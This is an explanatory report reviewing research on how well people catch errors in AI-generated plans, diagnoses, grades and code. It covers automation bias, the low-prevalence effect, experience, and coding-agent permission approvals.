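*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general form of this calculation. The number of undetected errors is the number of items times the share that contain an error times the share of errors that reviewers miss. Naito also shows that if review work grows by a steady percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity. If the work grows 30% a year and staffing is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and Naito did not fit it to data from any institution.

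Surges as large as the one in the example do happen. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, as Naito notes. The office can't control how many applications it gets, because anyone can apply for a patent, but a site engineer who asks a model for twelve plans can ask for four instead.

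Organisations may be reluctant to slow down, because they adopted the AI to save time and careful checking could use up the time saved. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gives a hypothetical case in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. An AI system prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them, which may be longer than the whole job took before.

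### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

If the share of flawed plans did fall to 3.8%, the reviewer with twelve plans a day would meet a flawed one about every two days. That might make each one harder to catch. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when Wolfe and colleagues (2005) reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

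Reviewers may miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, which can reduce the benefit of better plans but can't cancel a large improvement. At Wolfe's rates, 1,000 searches would produce 35 misses if half of them contained a target, but only 3 if one in a hundred did. Similarly, if only 2.7% of the twelve daily plans were flawed, a reviewer who caught nothing would approve 0.32 flawed plans a day, the same number as the thorough reviewer who checks four.

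Much of the effect seems to come from a change in what people are willing to report. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a 2026 meta-analysis, concludes that rare targets make people slower to decide that a target is present, but don't consistently make them worse at telling targets from other items. This can be reasonable when a reviewer is unsure. Suppose a vague paragraph is twice as common in flawed plans as in sound ones. If half of all plans are flawed, a plan with such a paragraph has a 67% chance of being flawed. If one in a hundred is flawed, the chance is 2%, and a reviewer who objected to every such plan would nearly always be wrong. Approving these plans is still a poor policy when a missed flaw does far more harm than a needless objection.

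Inattention may contribute as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. More training in what errors look like would do little for a reviewer who isn't paying attention.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to reading plans. In most of these experiments people looked at pictures, and many of them learned after each answer whether they were right. The meta-analysis found that this feedback strengthens the effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports that the effect disappeared, and may have reversed slightly, when online volunteers judged images of skin lesions without feedback.

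*When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on security staff who fail to spot rare fake IDs, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted coloured dots. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple ones blue. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a bad plan might similarly start objecting to trivial faults.

People who approve plans seldom find out soon whether they were right, so the classic tendency to miss problems more often when they are rare may be weaker for them than in the laboratory. But the effect also appeared in a simulated office job in which people handled 300 emails, some of them cyberattacks. The attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. Handling email involves reading, as plan review does, but a suspicious message is easier to recognise than a step missing from a plan.

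### Accepting wrong figures from an AI

People can let errors through even when errors are common. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 online participants each saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

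Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This small extra step made them accept more wrong figures but also reject fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The step mainly made people less willing to object, much as the rarity of errors does. In many workplaces, a reviewer can similarly approve a plan with one click but usually has to write an explanation to reject it.

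The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of mistakes such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the table but broke one of the rules for what counted, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Matching a number to a cell was fairly easy, but knowing whether it was the right kind of number required some understanding of emissions reporting, which few online participants have.

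Some of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. The study's design may partly explain their advantage, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicion. In an office where 5% of figures are wrong, the same suspicion could add more false alarms than correct rejections.

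A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was only 75p. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. This is some evidence against the worry that the pilots in the flight-planning experiment accepted a bad route because they had just seen two good ones, although seeing three emissions tables is a much weaker experience than seeing two successful flight plans.

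Beck and colleagues had no comparison group that read the tables without an AI's figure, so it isn't clear how many of these mistakes, especially those about the rules, people would have made anyway.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents provide a much larger record of people approving a machine's proposals. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before running a command on the user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many users are clicking through by reflex.

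A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are judging requests well. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve the other 97%. A reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would stop only about one of the dangerous ones. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

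The figure also leaves out approvals that users gave in advance. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the computer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an earlier study by Anthropic, found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A user who approves every request may still be supervising well if they watch the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong.

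Anthropic also ran a test that avoids this problem. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. This is strong evidence of careless approval, at least among people in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

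The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have grown careless out of habit, or those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans come up less often than permission requests and contain more to disagree with. But a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user found an error, since they may have changed their mind or preferred another approach. The coding-agent users interviewed for *Waypoint* often checked only whether a plan matched their request, which could lead them to reject many plans and still miss substantive errors. Nobody knows how many of the rejected or approved plans were flawed.

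### Does lack of time cause misses?

Few studies test anything like the worked example's assumption that a reviewer with a third of the time catches half as many errors. Beck and colleagues recorded how long participants spent on each table, but let them choose their own pace. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, the researchers found that slower participants caught more wrong figures and were more accurate, though they also rejected more right ones. Careful people may take longer, so this doesn't prove that extra time would help a hasty reviewer.

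Experiments that control how much time people have show mixed results. In their review of earlier work, Beck and colleagues note that Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection did not improve when Wolfe and colleagues forced people to respond more slowly in searches for rare targets.

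Patent examination is the closest match to the worked example. When examiners are promoted, they get fewer hours for each application. Research that Naito cites found that they then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. Promotions were not random, and promoted examiners differ from junior ones in other ways. But examiners are professionals judging long documents in their own field, and the experience that comes with promotion should have improved their decisions.

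| Research | What differed | Who set it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | How long the algorithm took | Researchers | Less trust in slow predictions; no test of review |
| Tan and colleagues | How long the model took to start answering | Researchers | Lower ratings for the quickest answers; no test of review |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Time to decide | Researchers | More reliance on the AI's suggestion with less time |
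| Wolfe and colleagues | Pace of visual search | Researchers | No gain from a slower pace |
| Patent research cited by Naito | Hours for each application | The patent office, through promotions | Less search and weaker patents with less time |
| Beck and colleagues | Time on the task | Participants | More catches and more false alarms among slower people |
| Anthropic | Number of earlier requests | Not reported as random | Fewer catches later in a session |

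Wolfe's result may differ from the patent research because the two tasks allow different uses of extra time. Someone who looks at a picture for longer still has only the picture, whereas a patent examiner with another hour can search for earlier inventions. Reviewing a plan is more like examining a patent application, because most of a plan's substantive errors can be found only by checking it against a lease, a staff list or a colleague's knowledge. Extra time would then help reviewers who use it to look for that evidence, but not those who reread the plan.

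## Does experience in the field protect a reviewer?

An experienced reviewer has less to look up than a beginner because they already know, from years on the job, some of the evidence that a plan leaves out. Yet among the airline pilots, flying hours had no apparent link to performance. In studies of radiologists, experience did help people resist wrong suggestions from an AI, but in one of them even veterans got most of the misleading cases wrong. Most of the research below is about diagnoses, and the rest is about grades and ratings, so it applies to plans only indirectly.

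### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned every image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next, such as wait for the next routine screening or take a biopsy. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

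The table combines their results with each group's average experience, as reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced readers | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced readers | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
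| 5 very experienced readers | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 misleading cases, the inexperienced readers got two or three right on average, and the very experienced ones five or six. The very experienced group had only five people, but a lead that large is unlikely to be due to chance (Welch's t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p of about 0.001). The inexperienced and middle groups didn't clearly differ, so a few extra months of practice seem to have made little difference.

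All three groups scored about 80% when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would conclude that experience made no difference.

Nobody in the study read the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 cases may have been so hard that readers would have got them wrong anyway, and the very experienced readers may simply have known more of the answers. The right suggestions probably also raised the scores in the third column. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore reflects the help from good suggestions, the harm from bad ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases.

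A trial with pathologists shows that automation bias can look more severe than it is when a study has no baseline of unaided diagnoses. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes 120 readings in which the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong one in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 diagnoses had gone from right to wrong. Over the whole trial, 477 of 5,264 diagnoses went from wrong to right with the AI's help.

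*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has a baseline, because its nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. In some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Without the AI, all three experience groups rated about 60% of these scans as unremarkable. With the false finding shown, the rate fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Since the groups started out level, better unaided judgement can't explain why the very experienced readers' rate didn't fall. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings by a few people, so the result doesn't prove that experts are immune to automation bias.

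### Residents working from written reports

Like a plan's reviewer, the doctors in one breast-imaging study worked from text. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 invented cases to 20 residents, who are doctors training in a specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast radiology. Each case described the patient and the findings in words, followed by an AI's estimate of the cancer risk and an interpretation of that estimate. About half of the estimates were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents then recommended a biopsy, more imaging, an early follow-up or routine screening.

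The early-stage residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3%, respectively. The danger was clearest in the cancer cases, where a wrong estimate made the disease look less likely. The early-stage residents' accuracy in those cases fell from 92% to 48%, while the advanced residents' did not fall.

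Residents resisted wrong advice much better than radiologists with a decade of practice, probably because the tasks differed. In the simulation, a written report described the findings in the image, so an advanced resident only had to know what those findings usually mean. The radiologists had to see the findings for themselves, and a suggestion can change what a person thinks they see. The scoring was also more lenient for the residents, who could choose the right next step without classifying the case correctly, whereas the radiologists needed the right category. And because half of the estimates were wrong from the start, an advanced resident had good reason to become suspicious of them.

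Other features of the simulation may have made the advanced group look better than it was. Two radiologists designed the cases with ChatGPT and agreed on the correct answers themselves, so the cases may have been closer to textbook examples than real patients are. As in the mammogram study, nobody judged the cases without an estimate. The advanced residents also had more general training, so the benefit may not come specifically from the breast placement.

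*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with similar results, tested 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Medical students doing the same task deferred noticeably more to wrong advice. But experienced physicians were more easily swayed if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

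### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested a different kind of preparation. The 44 participants were qualified doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to ChatGPT's recommendations for every case. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six.

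Three doctors who did not know each participant's group scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did not affect scores on the three cases without them, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

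Doctors in the trial still lost 14 points after 20 hours of training, but the trial can't show whether the course helped. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained doctors might have lost the same amount, or they might have lost 25 points.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's reply to the trial raised the more basic objection that any inaccurate information misleads reasoning. The doctors' scores might have fallen just as far if the same wrong diagnoses had come from a colleague or a textbook. On this view, the trial demonstrates the effect of bad information and is only weak evidence of an effect specific to machines.

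The objection is reasonable because both groups in the trial received AI advice and differed only in whether some of it was wrong. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to give the same cases to three groups: one with no advice, one with wrong advice labelled as an AI's, and one with the same wrong advice labelled as a colleague's. Suppose doctors score 80% with no advice and 60% with the wrong advice labelled as an AI's. If they also score 60% with the advice labelled as a colleague's, the wrong advice accounts for the whole 20-point loss. If they score 70%, half of the loss is due to the AI label.

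For physicians, the available evidence favours Zwaan and colleagues. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Following the AI's wrong advice still counts as automation bias, but the result weakens the idea that doctors are more easily misled by machines than by people. A warning that advice came from an AI would do little to help a doctor who is misled just as easily by both.

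### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

The experiment with teachers, in which only the label on a wrong grade varied, gives a more complicated answer. The paper on it, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), is clearer than the press coverage about what the teachers saw and did.

The researchers recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece, who had taught for about 20 years on average. Each saw one student's answers with a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list beside the work marked each of its five parts as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Each teacher then graded the work, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the fair one.

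Teachers corrected the harsh grade less fully when the 5 was attributed to an AI. The average distance was 1.59 points under the AI label and 1.39 under the colleague label. For the lenient grade, it was 1.81 under the AI label and 1.93 under the colleague label, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figure of 22% for harsh grades comes from a statistical model that adjusts for teachers' characteristics and estimates the effect at 0.30 points. The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%.

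Roughly half or more of the three-point error remained in the teachers' grades, whether the suggested grade came from a person or a machine. This is striking because they could have worked out the fair grade by counting the correct parts. The AI label accounts for a fraction of a point, while the wrong number itself seems to have had a much larger effect. However, the researchers didn't ask anyone to grade the work without seeing the 5, and teachers might have departed from the official answer anyway. Some insisted in their comments that a fair grade should take account of a student's illness, learning difficulties or home life.

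Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. Their data don't fit this explanation well, because teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one. The teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

The effect of the AI label on harsh grades didn't vary significantly with years of teaching. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The paper makes a weaker claim, that the label had a clear effect within each of those groups and no clear effect among the other teachers. The estimates for some of the groups overlap, and finding a clear effect in one group but not in another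 doesn't establish that the two differ.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

The teachers could plainly see the error but corrected only part of it. *EduPanel*, the study of teaching videos, measured both noticing a fault and acting on it, which are separate steps.

The study's 12 experts had university degrees and some teaching experience. They first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without any help. For each rating, they then saw an AI's score and reasons, marked how far they agreed on a five-point scale, and could change their own rating. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones. They told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and to "verify, don't copy", but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

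If a rating of 1 or 2 on the agreement scale counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI's correct scores, which were false alarms. They could therefore tell good scores from bad ones to a useful degree, unlike the online participants who distrusted good and flawed plans equally often. The experts caught larger errors more easily, catching 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They did slightly better with undeserved praise (51%) than with undeserved criticism (40%).

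The experts seldom changed their ratings, revising 21% after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. An expert who spots a wrong AI score has no reason to change a sound rating, so the low revision rate doesn't show that they failed to act on what they noticed. The harmful revisions were those that moved towards the planted score. These made up 17% of the revisions after planted errors, or about 11 of 312 ratings.

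The experts were safe because they had already given their own rating, and it stood unless they changed it. An AI-written plan, by contrast, stands unless the reviewer objects, so a reviewer who has a doubt and does nothing approves the error. If reviewers notice 44% of errors, an organisation can't assume they will stop that many.

A doubt may also be too weak to act on. The experts' average agreement with the planted errors was 2.73, close to the middle of the scale, compared with 3.85 for correct scores. Many of them seem to have been uneasy but not sure. The early-stage radiology residents' doubts were also weak. When the AI's estimate was wrong, their typical confidence in it dropped from 4 to 3 out of 5, while the advanced residents' dropped from 5 to 1. The early-stage residents still chose the wrong next step in more than half of those cases.

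Holding back an objection can also be sensible when errors are rare. At the video study's rates, an expert who saw 1,000 AI scores, 50 of them wrong, would object to 22 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones, so about four in five objections would be mistaken. Whether to object anyway depends on how easily someone can check the doubt. If a phone call to the supplier would settle it, stopping a plan that would fail is worth several mistaken objections.

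### What experience supplies

Experienced people know what to expect. Sánchez describes how doctors build up "illness scripts", mental outlines of who tends to get a disease, what it does to the body and how it shows itself. When a diagnosis doesn't fit the outline, the doctor has reason to question it. A ward manager probably has a similar outline for discharging a patient and may notice that a plan never orders the medicines to take home. A newcomer without such an outline has to rely on the plan to know which steps are necessary. Xu similarly contrasts experts, who can test an AI's explanation against what they already know, with less experienced people, who may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

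Experience also teaches people where things usually go wrong. A site engineer who has waited ten weeks for a permit will closely check a schedule that allows four. This knowledge should help most with spotting missing steps and ignored uncertainty, though none of these studies tested that directly. Expertise reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them, as shown by the car mechanics who misjudged an incomplete list of causes.

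Experience protects a reviewer only in the subject it covers. One of the teaching videos placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated it alone, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge. The AI caught the mistake. The experts knew about teaching, but spotting this error required knowledge of biology. A plan for a new clinic may involve building work, staffing and data protection, and few reviewers have long experience of all three.

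Doctors can also lose their advantage when the evidence is statistical. Digital Health Insights describes research by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed exactly as often without the treatment as with it, and the doctors failed to notice. They did about as badly as lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers. Years of seeing patients may offer little preparation for comparing healing rates.

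### What can cancel it

Dratsch warned in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that automation bias may become a concern in breast screening because the work is repetitive and highly standardised. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The additional misses were omission errors, made by readers who already did this work for the health service. The sample was small and contained far more AI errors than would occur in normal practice, so the size of the fall may be different there.

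Past success with a tool can have a similar effect. Dratsch and colleagues feared that radiologists who come to trust an AI might "start mindlessly following" it, as quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Their experiment began with ten correct suggestions, but every reader saw them, so the experiment can't show how much those ten contributed. A reviewer who has used a reliable tool for years would have to overcome a much longer record of success.

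Reviewers can err by having too little confidence in their own judgement or too much. In the mammogram study, the inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. Given those beliefs, following the AI was reasonable. Experienced reviewers trust their own judgement more, which helps when the AI is wrong but can hurt when it is right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. According to an essay summarised by Medical Economics, the tendency to distrust and override algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

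The good results for experienced people are hard to interpret, because someone who ignored every suggestion would also look resistant to wrong ones. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues acknowledge that they measured accuracy, not reasoning, so they can't tell whether the advanced residents reconsidered each case or simply dismissed the AI. The residents' accuracy was high in both conditions, so they would have lost little accuracy by dismissing it. In work where the AI is usually better than the reviewer, the same habit would be underreliance and could make reviews much less accurate.

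### Experience with AI is something else

A reviewer can know the work well but know little about AI, or the reverse. The radiology studies compared people with different amounts of practice in reading scans, whereas Qazi and colleagues' course covered language models and could not have taught the doctors any new diagnoses. A manager choosing someone to check a staffing plan should therefore not treat a certificate in AI literacy as a substitute for experience of running a rota.

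There is little evidence that familiarity with AI by itself protects reviewers. Among the online participants who judged plans for everyday tasks, experience with language models barely correlated with trusting the right plans. Teachers who were confident with technology deferred to harsh AI grades at least as much as other teachers. It might still help reviewers to learn how a particular system tends to fail from examples in their own field, but none of these studies tested that. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* instead tested a prompt during the review itself, with 72 physicians who had already had AI training.

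Using AI may even weaken the protection that experience gives. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without the AI in the three months afterwards. The researchers did not assign clinics or patients at random, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed, so the AI may not have caused the fall. If it did, an organisation that relies on experienced staff to catch an AI's mistakes would need to keep them doing some of the work without it.

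## How do reviewers with different qualifications judge the same plan?

Experience mainly protects reviewers against automation bias in their own subject, and most plans cover several subjects. Reviewers can differ in four kinds of knowledge, each of which can expose errors that the others can't. Subject knowledge covers how the work is done. Knowledge of planning and method lets a reviewer tell whether the steps, quantities and measurements fit together. Local knowledge covers the particular place, staff and budget, and knowledge of the AI tool covers what it can do and how it tends to fail.

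### One plan, four kinds of knowledge

Suppose a health centre asks an AI assistant for a plan to vaccinate 300 people against flu in a village hall in one day. The plan is tidy but contains four errors.

| Kind of knowledge | Error in the plan | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Staff keep the vaccines in a freezer overnight, which ruins them | A nurse |
| Planning and method | Two nurses give 300 six-minute appointments in eight hours | A clinic manager |
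| Local conditions | The event is on a Thursday, when the hall hosts a market | The hall's caretaker |
| AI tool | The assistant texts everyone a reminder the evening before, although it can't send messages | Someone who uses the assistant regularly |

The manager needs only multiplication to find the staffing shortage, because the appointments take 30 hours of nursing time and two nurses have 16 between them. The caretaker may know nothing about vaccines or schedules, and a doctor who has given thousands of injections could still miss three of the plan's errors and approve it. Job titles are only a rough guide to which errors a reviewer will notice, though, since the nurse may have been booking that hall for years.

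Knowledge of the tool is the easiest kind of knowledge to overlook, but people needed it to spot the flaw in the plan for two currency trades.

### Twenty professionals and a circular model

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 employees of a large technology company the same task and the same AI agent. Five were data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. They had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicted which employees would leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left, as noted in the written instructions, so participants had to construct a stand-in.

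The agent tended to build this stand-in from the same figures it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label anyone who often works late as a likely leaver, then train a model to predict those labels from how late people work. The model would match the labels more than 90% of the time, but only because it had recovered the agent's rule, without learning anything about who actually leaves.

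Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of their notebooks (documents that combine code, results and text) contained this circularity without their creators noticing. Only two participants recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists the researchers classed as experts.

"Expert" here means someone who rated their own data-science experience and confidence highly. The eight experts were the five data scientists, two product managers and an engineer. Among those who trained a model, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices handed in a circular one. Only two people noticed the flaw, both of them experts, so the other two novices avoided it without recognising it. The experts' advantage in recognising the flaw is uncertain, because even if expertise made no difference, both people who noticed would be experts about one time in seven by chance.

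Participants also answered five questions about what they had built, such as which figures the model used. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, and no novice scored above 60%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. The scores varied so much that Welch's t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p of about 0.12, so the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

How much people delegated to the agent seems to have mattered at least as much as what they knew. The low-scoring experts had delegated heavily. One ran three agents, didn't check their intermediate results and ran out of time before he could review the output. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. Across the sample, participants who kept more control tended to understand more (correlation 0.73) but finish less (−0.59). Two designers handed in complete notebooks and got none of the five questions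 right. A manager who saw only the notebooks might well have preferred theirs to the half-built one of a data scientist who understood the problem.

### What the same people found in a flawed plan

Ma and colleagues then took the AI away and asked participants to improve a written plan, telling them that their AI agent had produced it. The plan described how to analyze which employees used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether those who used it spent more or less time in meetings and on email. The researchers had planted five flaws in it.

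| Flaw in the plan | Caught by, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used Copilot, so nobody can work out what share adopted it | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 |
| Measures adoption only by days of use | 9 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 |
| Presents the correlations to managers as a bar chart | 4 |

Participants made 39 of the 100 possible catches across the five flaws. This is one of the most direct measurements of how well working professionals review an AI-written plan, though Ma and colleagues don't report false alarms. All five flaws concern method or presentation, and participants could find them without a lease, a staff list or a phone call. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the flaws in plans that depend on local facts.

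Participants next criticised a notebook that carried out the same analysis and contained the same five flaws. They made only 28 of the 100 possible catches, perhaps because some saw no need to repeat what they had just corrected. The notebook had three further flaws that a reader could find only by checking one part against another. Three people noticed that a chart's scale made tiny differences look large. Nobody noticed that the code didn't do what the text described, or that the written interpretation left out the main result, that Copilot use had almost no relationship with time spent collaborating.

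According to Ma and colleagues, people in different jobs looked for different things. Designers asked why the analysis was needed and concentrated on the visuals, product managers asked about the deliverable and its audience, and data scientists and engineers looked first at the method. This would be expected if people learn from their jobs which questions to ask. But the published counts combine all 20 participants, so they don't show whether designers were more likely to catch the bar chart. Each job had five people, so one person's result would change a group's catch rate by 20 percentage points.

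The study had 20 participants from one company, working on one kind of task under time pressure. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses, and the evidence is too weak to justify choosing reviewers by job title.

### When researchers carried out the plans

Research proposals offer a rare chance to compare experts' opinions of a plan with the results of following it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), specialists in language technology reviewed research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than other researchers' ideas but slightly less feasible.

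For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from that study, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers chose a topic but received an idea at random, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. A panel of specialists that only partly overlapped with the first then reviewed the papers blind. The table gives average scores out of 10.

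| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the human ideas 0.63, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI ideas lost their early lead and ended up slightly behind, but the final gap is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so it doesn't establish that they were worse.

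Unlike the later reviewers, the first reviewers could not see whether the experiments were successful and thorough. They mostly commented on the idea itself and seldom on the design of the experiments, and they almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some openly assumed success, including one who wrote that the idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough".

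Knowledge of local conditions, such as which evaluations are practical, also affected reviewers' judgements. Reviewers liked one AI idea because it called for native speakers and cultural experts to judge the results. The researcher who carried it out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same change to six AI ideas and no human ones. Si and colleagues found that the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when they left those six out, so the change explains only a small part of the fall.

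The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from a machine, so deference to one can't explain their initial enthusiasm. They knew the subject well, yet their early scores were mostly only weakly related to the same ideas' later scores. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, and the AI-generated ones came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Newer models may propose more workable experiments, but that wouldn't make it easier for reviewers to tell from a written plan which ones will work.

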